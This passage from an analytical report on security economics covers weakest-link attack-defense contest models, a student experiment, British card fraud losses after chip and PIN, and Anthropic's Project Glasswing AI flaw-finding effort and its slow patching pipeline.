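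The assumption that AI lowers the costs of attack and defense equally is therefore a useful starting point, not a forecast. It shows that cheap AI need not favor attackers just because they need only one success. In this model, the imbalance worsens if AI lowers the cost of attacking by more than the cost of defending. The defender's cost has to include fixing flaws, so AI that finds them cheaply but leaves the fixing to people would not lower the two costs equally.

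### When the higher spender always wins

The proportional rule, or lottery rule, leaves much to chance. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, studied the opposite extreme, in which whoever spends more at a point always wins it. Economists call this the auction rule, because it works like an auction in which the losing bidder also pays. It suits attacks that flood a website with traffic to knock it offline, where the side with more capacity wins. The lottery rule better suits a search for unknown flaws, where a small team can get lucky.

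Both rules belong to one family, in which a point holds with probability

xD^r / (xD^r + xA^r)

With r = 1, this is the lottery rule, and spending 15 against 5 wins 75% of the time. With r = 2, it wins 90% of the time, and as r grows without limit, the chance of winning approaches 100%, which is the auction rule. In a contest over a single point, any r above 2 already gives both sides the same expected payoffs as the auction rule.

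The attacker behaves very differently when the rule changes. Under the lottery rule, the attacker spreads effort over every point, even though one success is enough, because the first unit spent at a point raises the chance of winning there more than the tenth does. In the example with four points, the attacker spends 12.9 in total and wins 52% of the time. The attacker would win only 44% of the time by putting all 12.9 into one point.

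Under the auction rule, the attacker targets at most one point, chosen at random, and spends a random amount on it. The defender either spends random amounts on every point or spends nothing. Both sides randomize because an opponent who could predict their spending could win by spending slightly more, or save money by not competing.

The attacker makes a single attack because of how the defender can coordinate the defense. Suppose the defender draws one random number and spends that amount at every point. An attacker who beats that number anywhere wins, so only the attacker's largest bid matters and smaller bids are wasted. Kovenock and Roberson prove that the attacker strikes at most one point in every equilibrium.

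The defender now sometimes gives up, but only when vD is less than n × vA. With prizes of 200 for the defender and 40 for the attacker, that means more than five points. With four points, the defender spends 80 on average and holds all of them 60% of the time, partly because the attacker stays away 20% of the time. Average spending reaches 100 with five points, then drops to 50 with ten and 25 with twenty. The defender gives up 50% of the time with ten points and 75% of the time with twenty. The defender's spending therefore rises and then falls under both rules, which makes that pattern more credible than any particular number in the tables.

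Kovenock and Roberson's model can also be used to value backup copies. If the attacker has to defeat every one of m copies to do damage, the group counts as 1/m of an entry point. If two of the defender's four points each get one backup, each of those two counts as half a point, so the four count as three. The defender's expected payoff then doubles from 40 to 80, before subtracting the price of the backups. The calculation holds only if the copies do not share a flaw.

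A defender in these games can keep whatever money is left. A security department often can't, because it receives a budget for the year and loses what it does not use. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, review a version for this case, in which the defender has a budget X, the attacker has a budget Y, and the higher spender wins each point. The budgets only have to balance on average, which makes the mathematics easier. The defender does as well as if there were a single point and the attacker had n times the money. The chance that everything holds is

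X / (2nY) if X is less than nY

1 − nY / (2X) otherwise

An attacker with a budget of 10 is evenly matched with a defender who has four points and a budget of 40. To hold all four points 90% of the time, the defender needs 200. Holding ten points 90% of the time takes 500, so the necessary budget grows in proportion to the number of points. For the dental practices it grew faster, because each new point added its own independent risk. Here, a new point doesn't add to the attacker's fixed budget.

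If the defender's budget stays at 40, the chance of holding every point falls from 50% with four points to 20% with ten and 10% with twenty. Someone who looked only at security spending would see no change, even though most of the protection was gone.

### Ninety-six students play the game

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both rules at Purdue University with 96 undergraduates. Every game had four points and a defender's prize of 200 tokens. The researchers varied the rule (lottery or auction) and the attacker's prize (40 or 80 tokens), which gave four versions of the game. The instructions used neutral words, such as "boxes" for the points, to keep ideas about hackers or soldiers from affecting how the students played.

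Each student played 40 rounds under only one of the rules, 20 with each of the attacker's two prizes. In each set of 20, they attacked for 10 rounds and defended for 10, facing a randomly chosen opponent every round. After each round, they saw where both players had put their tokens and who had won. At the end, the computer picked four rounds for payment at 26 tokens to the dollar. With a $20 fee for taking part, students earned $25 on average for about 80 minutes.

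The two prizes fall on either side of the threshold above which a defender should sometimes give up. When the attacker's prize is 40, theory predicts that defenders always defend. When it is 80, they should spend nothing in 17% of rounds under the lottery rule and in 37.5% under the auction rule. In the table, spending is the average number of tokens per point, and each cell gives the prediction, then the result.

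| Rule and attacker's prize | Defender's spending | Attacker's spending | Attacker wins | Defender covers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 16.1 / 19.4 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 52% / 51% | 0% / 5% |
| Lottery, 80 | 13.1 / 19.3 | 5.3 / 7.8 | 74% / 68% | 17% / 12% |
| Auction, 40 | 20.0 / 24.4 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 40% / 33% | 0% / 6% |
| Auction, 80 | 15.6 / 15.8 | 6.3 / 7.7 | 69% / 68% | 37.5% / 30% |

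The students came closest to the theory in how often they won. When the attacker's prize doubled, the share of rounds attackers won rose from 51% to 68% under the lottery rule and from 33% to 68% under the auction rule. All four rates were within seven percentage points of the predictions.

Defenders also understood that a partial defense is useless. Under the lottery rule, they covered all four points in 92% of rounds when the attacker's prize was 40 and in 84% when it was 80. Under the auction rule, they did so in 87% and 62% of rounds, respectively. In most of the remaining rounds, they covered nothing. They covered one, two or three points in only 3 to 8% of rounds.

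The students gave up less readily than the theory predicts. Doubling the attacker's prize raised the share of rounds without any defense by 7 percentage points under the lottery rule and by 24 under the auction rule, compared with predicted increases of 17 and 37.5. These increases are more informative than the share itself, because some students spent nothing even when defending was worthwhile, perhaps out of confusion or fatigue.

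Nearly everyone spent more than the model predicted. Average spending was 21 to 47% above the prediction under the lottery rule, for both attackers and defenders, and 1 to 22% above it under the auction rule. Many other contest experiments have found similar overspending, and Kovenock and colleagues list possible explanations that include errors of judgment, impulsiveness and the pleasure of winning. Spending fell somewhat over the rounds, so inexperience probably explains part of the excess.

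Defenders lost the most under the lottery rule. When the attacker's prize rose to 80, they should have cut their spending from 16.1 to 13.1 tokens per point, but it barely changed, going from 19.4 to 19.3. They gave up more often, but in the rounds when they defended, they spent about 22 tokens per point, up from about 20. As a result, they lost an average of 14 tokens per round, while a defender who never spent anything would have lost none.

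The paper nevertheless lists lower defense spending among the predictions that held under both rules. Its figures support this only for the auction rule, where spending fell from 24.4 to 15.8. Under the lottery rule, the estimated change is a drop of 0.08 tokens with a standard error of 1.97, which is too large to rule out either the predicted cut of three tokens or an increase of the same size. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people defend less against stronger attackers when luck plays a large part, the case that most resembles a hunt for flaws.

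In theory, attackers under the lottery rule should have attacked all four points, but they did so in only 24% of rounds with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger one. In more than half of rounds they attacked one point or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that students found it natural to aim for the one success they needed. The same habit would explain why attackers followed the theory so well under the auction rule, where they attacked at most one point in 89% and 81% of rounds. If so, they were mostly following a rule of thumb there rather than working out the best strategy.

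It is less clear that the habit lowered their earnings. With the smaller prize, attacks on all four points earned 6.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.8 for attacks on one, when players who spent wildly are left out. But with every player included, the gap almost disappears (3.1 against 2.8), and with the larger prize single attacks did very slightly better. Players who attacked everywhere were more likely to overspend, which offset the advantage.

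*A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) reports similar behavior in a second experiment with Clark and Konrad's game. Both sides again overspent, attackers chose a single point 30% of the time, and defenders gave up 11% of the time. The paper attributes much of this to players responding sensibly to opponents who did not play sensibly.

It also raises an objection to the game itself. An attacker who can choose the timing would rather try the points one after another than all at once, because getting in at the first point saves the effort of attacking the second. The contest that Clark and Konrad describe would then never take place. Real intruders can usually attack in sequence, so the formulas probably understate what they gain from having many points to try. The effect on the defender is harder to predict, because a defender who survives the first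 attempt can adjust before the next.

### From students to security budgets

Testing students is a reasonable way to see whether people understand the incentives in a weakest-link game. These students had 40 rounds of practice, knew both prizes and saw the result every time. Most still overspent, and under the lottery rule defenders kept spending on defenses that had already failed. Professional defenders rarely know what an attacker stands to gain, how much effort an attack took, or how many entry points they have, so their budgets might well be further from the best one than the students' were.

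They could also err in the other direction. A student who won as a defender in a round selected for payment earned less than $8, and may also have valued seeing the win on the screen. A manager who prevents a breach usually sees nothing, and is spending money that other departments want. The experiment can't show whether overspending would persist under those conditions, or how often a bank or hospital would give up, since the law may require it to protect its customers' records whatever the cost.

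All 96 students also defended four points, so the prediction that budgets rise with the first few points and then fall remains untested in the laboratory. Cheaper attacks also remain untested, because the researchers raised the attacker's prize instead of lowering the cost of an attack. The two changes have the same effect in theory, but people may react to them differently. Data on the losses and spending of defenders whose attackers' costs actually changed would give a firmer answer.

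## British card fraud: defending one point at a time

In the four-box games, both sides spend on every front at once. A defender can also protect a few entry points, see which others attackers turn to, and then protect those. British banks did roughly this with payment cards, and the industry has published its losses for every year since.

In the early 2000s, British cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe, and shoppers signed for purchases. Criminals could copy the stripe onto a blank card, or steal a card and forge the signature. The banks then added a chip, which is much harder to copy, and had shoppers type a four-digit PIN instead of signing. The scheme began in January 2005 and became compulsory in February 2006 in shops that had the equipment, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS* (2006). *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the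 security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the scheme's cost at £1–2 billion.

### Where the fraud went

The table shows losses on British cards in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The figures for 2004 to 2008 come from APACS, then the payments industry's association, as reported by Electronic Payments International. Those for 2012 come from Light Blue Touchpaper, and those for 2025 come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

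| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases without the card (online, phone, mail) | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 245.8 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 42.1 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 109.8 |
| Cards stolen in the mail | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| Card accounts opened or taken over by a thief | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 32.1 | 54.0 |
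| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 388.0 | 594.9 |

The PIN made stolen cards much less useful. Between 2004 and 2008, losses fell by 53% on lost or stolen cards and by 86% on cards taken from the mail. Losses in British shops dropped from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007.

Counterfeiting fell at first, then rose above its old level. Cards still had a magnetic stripe for use in countries without chip readers, so criminals copied stripes in Britain and used the copies abroad. Chip and PIN also gave thieves more places to record PINs, because shoppers now typed them in shops as well as at cash machines. Finextra's *Jump in card fraud abroad drives up UK losses* (2007) reported that losses abroad rose from £48.1 million in the first half of 2006 to £108.8 million in the first half of 2007, while losses within Britain fell. Losses abroad for the whole of 2007 were £207.6 million,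 or 39% of all card losses, according to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*.

The rise in fraud losses on purchases made without the card is weaker evidence that fraud moved. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* reports that these losses grew by 24% in 2004, before the scheme began. Online shopping also grew faster than the losses did, from £6.6 billion in 2001 to £41.2 billion in 2008. Some of the increase in losses would probably have happened even if shops had kept using signatures.

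Still, by 2008 the two largest kinds of fraud were the two that chip and PIN did not cover, as The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* pointed out. Counterfeiting fell from 2009, which the industry attributed to other countries installing chip readers. Online fraud also fell, which the industry attributed to a password that banks began to request at checkout. Light Blue Touchpaper questions this second explanation, because banks changed their terms at the same time to make customers liable for purchases confirmed with the password. The published losses leave out any fraud that a bank refuses to refund, so part of the decline may be losses that customers bore instead.

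Total losses fell to a ten-year low of £341 million in 2011. They rose in 2012 as criminals went back to watching people type their PINs and tricking them out of their cards, according to Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics* (2013).

### Where the fraud is now

Fraudulent purchases made without the physical card accounted for 71% of card losses in 2025. Banks now often confirm these purchases by sending the customer a one-time passcode, but UK Finance reports that criminals talk customers into revealing it. The passcodes have still reduced what a thief gets from each card. The average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, though the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million.

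In the first half of 2026, fraud losses on purchases made without the physical card fell by 10% and losses on lost or stolen cards rose by 10%, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026). Losses to scams in which victims send the money themselves rose by 22% to £316 million, compared with £343.5 million for all fraud that the account holder did not authorize. UK Finance thinks better security is pushing criminals toward these scams. That fits the earlier pattern, but UK Finance wants technology and telecom companies to help pay for fraud prevention and has an interest in showing that the weak point lies outside the banks.

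For every £100 spent on British cards, criminals took about 14p in 2004, 12p in 2008 and 6p in 2025, so the fact that the fraud moved does not by itself mean card security has failed.

### The iterated weakest-link model

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) uses chip and PIN to illustrate a model in which a defender learns from attacks. The defender owns something valuable and faces n threats, each against a different entry point. Each threat has one defense, which blocks it completely.

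Each attack has a fixed cost. The attacker knows all the costs, but the defender has only estimates and may rank them wrongly. In every round, the defender chooses which points to protect. The attacker then attacks the cheapest unprotected point if the loot is worth more than the attack costs. The defender sees which point was attacked and can protect it from the next round on.

In the paper's main example, the defender's asset is worth $1 million and earns $50,000 per round. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and the attacker gains the same amount. The defender faces 25 threats, whose expected costs to the attacker rise in $1,000 steps from $15,000 to $39,000. The true costs vary around these estimates with a standard deviation of σ thousand dollars, so with σ = 1, about two thirds fall within $1,000 of the estimate.

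The remaining numbers appear in a later version of the model by Woods and Simpson (2018), in *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*. The game lasts 25 rounds, and k defenses together cost

0.05k² + 0.95k

thousand dollars per round. The first defense costs $1,000 and the eleventh adds $2,000, because defenses partly get in each other's way.

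If the defender knows every cost (σ = 0), it should block all eleven attacks that cost no more than the $25,000 they bring in. This costs $16,500 per round and prevents a loss of $25,000. As in the contests on many fronts, blocking only some of them wastes money.

When σ = 1, Böhme and Moore calculate that the defender should start with nine defenses, on the points that look easiest to attack. Suppose that attacking point 12 really costs $24,500, though the defender expected it to cost $26,000. Attacking point 10 costs $24,800, point 11 costs $25,600, and all later points cost more than $25,000.

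| Round | Points protected | Cost of defense | Cheapest open point | Loss from attack | Left from the $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–9 | $12,600 | Point 12, at $24,500 | $25,000 | $12,400 |
| 2 | 1–9 and 12 | $14,500 | Point 10, at $24,800 | $25,000 | $10,500 |
| 3 | 1–10 and 12 | $16,500 | Point 11, at $25,600 | None | $33,500 |

From the third round on, no attack is profitable. Over 25 rounds, the defender spends $406,600 on defense and loses $50,000 to attacks, for a total of $456,600. A cautious defender who protected the first 12 points from the start would have prevented both attacks but spent $465,000, because they would have paid in every round to protect point 11, which no attacker would have found worth attacking. But waiting takes 21 rounds to make up for the early losses, so the cautious defender would have done better in a shorter game.

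### When it pays to wait

From the same numbers, we can calculate how likely an attack must be before protecting a point in advance makes sense. For a defender with ten defenses, an eleventh would cost $50,000 over 25 rounds. Without it, the defender pays nothing if no attack on that point is profitable. If one is, the defender loses $25,000 in the first round and then pays $48,000 to protect the point in the other 24, for a total of $73,000. Protecting the point in advance is cheaper only if the chance of a profitable attack is above 50/73, or 68%. If there were only one round, and every other profitable point already had a defense, the threshold would be 8%.

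In Böhme and Moore's results, uncertainty affects the two kinds of game differently. The return in the last column is the defender's savings, minus defense spending, as a percentage of that spending.

| σ | Best number of defenses in a single round | Best number at the start of a repeated game | Rounds with an attack in the repeated game | Return on spending in the repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
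| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

In a single round, a little uncertainty leads the defender to protect one extra point as a margin of safety. When uncertainty is higher (σ = 4), the defender protects nothing, because fourteen defenses would cost $23,100 and still leave a 36% chance of an attack. That brings the expected total to about $32,000, compared with $25,000 for doing nothing. A defender who can respond to attacks doesn't need to give up, because each attack shows where the next defense will be useful.

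Woods and Simpson simulated the repeated game ten million times and also found that more uncertainty means fewer defenses at the start. Their numbers differ from Böhme and Moore's, probably because Böhme and Moore used an approximation, so the case for waiting is more reliable than any particular number of defenses. With σ = 1, Woods and Simpson get ten starting defenses instead of nine, and with σ = 4, they get a return of 48% instead of 35%.

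Late upgrades can cost extra, as when a bank must replace cards it has just issued. If every change of defenses costs another $25,000, the two upgrades in the worked example bring the total to $506,600, and protecting 12 points in advance is much cheaper. The chance of a profitable attack needed to justify installing the eleventh defense in advance drops from 68% to 51%. In Woods and Simpson's simulations with σ = 4, this charge raises the best number of starting defenses from eight to ten and cuts the return from 48% to 16%. With σ = 16, the return is negative, so the defender does better to accept a loss every round than to keep adding defenses in response to attacks.

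### Learning from other people's losses

Böhme and Moore's second example is botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to send spam and host fake websites. The criminals concentrate on the internet providers that do least to stop them, and move to others when a provider cleans up its network or shuts down. Attackers followed the same pattern in card fraud, but here the entry points belong to different companies. A provider that delays cleaning up its network may save money while the spam and fake websites harm other people. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model leaves out this harm, so a delay that is rational for one company can still be bad for the public.

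Companies can also learn from attacks on one another. Woods and Simpson simulated four similar companies whose insurer tells all of them which points attackers have used. With σ = 4, the share of rounds in which a company suffers an attack falls from 10% to about 5%. Sharing this information helps only if an attack costs the same at every company and the companies protect different points. If all four have the same defenses, the same attack hits all of them and they learn only one thing from it. The insurer may therefore have to require some companies to leave a more likely target open while they protect a less likely one, which none of them would choose on its own.

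### How far the steps go

A defender who learns from attacks does not have to cover every entry point at once. They spend more after each successful attack, until no open entry point is worth attacking. In the worked example, that takes two increases in spending. It would take more if new entry points kept appearing, as online shops and phone payments did for the banks, or if attacks became cheaper.

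When attack costs are known, the model's results are very sensitive to them. If all attacks became 12% cheaper, 14 would be profitable instead of 11, and the best defense budget would rise from $16,500 to $23,100 per round. If they became 15% cheaper, 15 would be profitable, and blocking them would cost $25,500, more than the $25,000 it saves. The defender would then stop defending altogether, so the budget again rises and then collapses. The change is this abrupt because so many attacks in the example cost only slightly more than the loot is worth, and real attack costs may be more spread out.

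Cheap AI probing could also let attackers test every point in one round. The model's attacker would learn nothing new from this, because it already knows every cost. Real attackers don't, so better probing would make them more like the model's attacker. If attackers also struck every profitable point at once, the defender in the worked example would lose $50,000 in the first round instead of $25,000 in each of the first two. The total over 25 rounds would rise by only $2,000, because the defender would learn about both points sooner.

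If an attacker could strike the same point ten times before its protection was in place, waiting could cost $250,000 instead of $25,000. The eleventh defense would then be worth buying in advance at a 17% chance of a profitable attack. Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on the speed of AI attacks, which the PaperCut case helps to measure.

Waiting also works only if the defender can notice and survive the loss. Banks can usually do both with card fraud, because customers see the payments on their statements and the average case in 2025 cost £158. A bank can spot a new method after a few thousand cases and still have nearly all its money. The dental practice with one database of patient records is much worse off, because a thief can copy everything in a single visit, perhaps without anyone noticing. If a breach cost the defender in the model $500,000 while the attacker still gained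 only $25,000, the eleventh defense would be worth buying at a 9% chance of a profitable attack. If the first breach would put the defender out of business, the defender couldn't use what it revealed to prevent another.

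## Project Glasswing: cheap AI search in defenders' hands

To prevent a breach, a defender has to find the flaws before an attacker does. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began a large test of how far AI can help with this. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits that Anthropic held back its public release. Instead, it gave about 50 organizations access so that they could search their own software first. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. In June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organizations, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*.

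In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Most of the details remain confidential, so outsiders can best follow the scans that Anthropic itself ran with the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and many companies build on them, but their maintainers are often volunteers.

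### The price of a search

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers ran the model about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines over the network. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 40, the average finding cost less than $500. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000.

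Many findings turn out to be minor. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it is serious. An attacker with a comparable model would pay about the same to search the same public code. Neither figure includes the cost of fixing the flaws.

### From a suspicion to a repaired device

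The model produces a list of candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Anthropic sends some of them to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce each problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. If the maintainers agree with the report, they write and test a patch and release a new version. They often publish a warning too, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog. Users then have to install the new version.

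One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have released a patch, but a device stays exposed until its manufacturer builds the patch into an update and someone installs it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for these stages on a dashboard. The table covers flaws of every severity and uses the May figures reported by Help Net Security.

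| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of the reports in the November column without a firm checking them, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. It had not yet reported many of the flaws the firms had confirmed. "Patched" means the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

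Between the two dates, the models added about 91 candidates per day, the firms checked 27 and maintainers patched three. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to check the 31,590 candidates still waiting, even if the models found nothing new.

The figures for serious flaws show the same drop. By May, the model had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were real flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. From the reviewers' results, Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 candidates would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. According to Help Net Security, the software company Echo warned that the checked findings were probably not a random sample. If reviewers received the most promising candidates first, the rest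 will contain a higher share of false alarms.

### Why so few patches?

Anthropic gave three reasons in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the details become public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count omits those fixes. The reports were also going to people who already had too much to do.

The 90 days have since passed for everything reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch. Some of them were duplicates or mistakes, but the early date can explain only part of the gap between reports and patches.

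There is better evidence that maintainers are overloaded. Several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. By contrast, companies using Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to the companies fixing their own code. In open-source software, a stranger usually has to report the flaw to a volunteer, who may have a day job. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only finished patches.

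The project's funding also favored search. At the launch, Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. The credits can pay for more searching, and perhaps for drafting patches, but not for a maintainer's time. The Atlantic Council describes another $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic and six other technology companies to help maintainers check reports and fix the flaws.

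In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports to maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, found that 11 were real but already known or repeated, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another cryptography project, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

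This removes the delay at the security firms by shifting the firms' work to the maintainers. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with serious reports, so it does little for the projects with the fewest people. Under the weakest-link rule, those projects matter most to a company that depends on many of them.

Maintainers have also received more than one report of the same flaw. By October, Anthropic had sent out nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), but the November dashboard counts only 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many reports because they repeated others, and some because it had withdrawn them.

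### Do the published numbers hold up?

Besides the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the two in September and found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger but 421 on the dashboard. The CVE counts didn't match either. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so the firm gains if customers distrust raw totals. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI scanning.

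By November, the gap had grown, with 217 patches in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, relies on the ledger and concludes that the project added only 15 fixes in two months, while the dashboard's total rose by 208. But Garrity also counts 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE once they have a fix, so the true number of patches is probably well above 217. Anthropic should still explain the difference between its two totals.

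The November ledger lists roughly 1,650 duplicates, which Anthropic's glossary defines as repeats of its own findings. They therefore don't support Garrity's inference that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Garrity's September finding that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them is better evidence that delay wastes work. An attacker could likewise find a flaw while it waits to be reported.

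The objection about severity is harder to answer. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know how people use it. For example, the model rated a flaw in the program Temporal as critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. But in a larger sample in May, 31% of the confirmed flaws that the model had rated high or critical turned out to be less serious.

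The security writer Bruce Schneier had broader doubts. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and it has since published details of some findings, but outsiders still can't check most of the candidates. Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but that is hard to establish without the missing data.

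### Five reports become one flaw

The best account from a maintainer whose code was scanned comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Curl has roughly 30 billion installations, in devices from phones to cars. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan in May that reported five flaws, which the model labeled as confirmed. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

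Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos searched code that had few easily found flaws left. The result is weak evidence about less carefully maintained software. Stenberg also thinks that AI tools in general find flaws far better than older automated tools, and that a project that doesn't use them leaves flaws for attackers to find.

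In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 more reports at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts five confirmed flaws, all minor, and 36 ordinary bugs. Three more reports described no bug, and the last recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a flaw, so somewhat fewer reports qualified. But the 41 real problems still needed work, and 11 remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote. Other projects had better results. At wolfSSL, only two of 74 reports were false, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026).

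Poor reports used to be curl's main problem with AI. Since spring 2026, most reports have been accurate, but there are too many of them. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report per day, twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg spent almost every working day checking claims, writing patches and drafting warnings, and worried that colleagues would burn out.

On October 26, the project began handling all low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping more people would help. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a patched version is out. Stenberg regrets this but sees no way to avoid it.

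### Twice as many known flaws

Most of the reports that overwhelm maintainers don't come from Anthropic. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the number of flaws published in the CVE catalog in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives another count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST, an association of security teams, underestimated the rise twice. In February it forecast about 59,000 for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), and in June it forecast 66,000.

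VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI search, although the flaws credited to Anthropic make up only about 0.5% of the year's total. Some of the growth comes only from better record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that two organizations had added old flaws to the catalog.

Large companies have fixed record numbers of software flaws. Microsoft fixed 622 in its main monthly update in July. Oracle fixed 1,449 that month, up from 309 in the same update a year earlier, and a Chrome update contained 433 fixes, up from 11, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google itself had found 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws.

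Cornelißen reports that the share of these flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At that share, the number of exploited flaws still rises with the total, from fewer than 700 at the 2025 total to 1,400 at 100,000. The US government's catalog of exploited flaws, however, showed no increase by July. It is a different list from VulnCheck's, so both results can be right, and neither shows how much urgent work defenders have gained.

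Installing every patch promptly is also risky. Hendrix and Faler report signs that hurried patches caused the November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. The Cloud Security Alliance points out in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that hospitals and power companies may take months or years to update equipment, because they need regulators' approval or can't switch it off.

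### Cheap search, slow repair

Glasswing shows that AI can make the search for flaws cheap without making remediation cheap, from checking a finding to installing the patch. A maintainer with 40 candidate flaws has to consider all of them, while an attacker can have a machine test them and needs only one that works.

In Clark and Konrad's contest model, equal percentage cuts in both sides' costs cancel out. But suppose half of the defender's costs go to finding flaws and half to fixing them, while the attacker pays only for search. If search becomes 90% cheaper for both, the attacker's costs fall by 90% and the defender's by only 45%. In the earlier example with four entry points and prizes of 200 and 40, the chance that every point holds drops from 48% to about 10%. Average defense spending also drops, from 64 to 19, because the defender now gives up about 70% of the time. If fixing also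 became 90% cheaper, the chance that every point holds would return to 48%.

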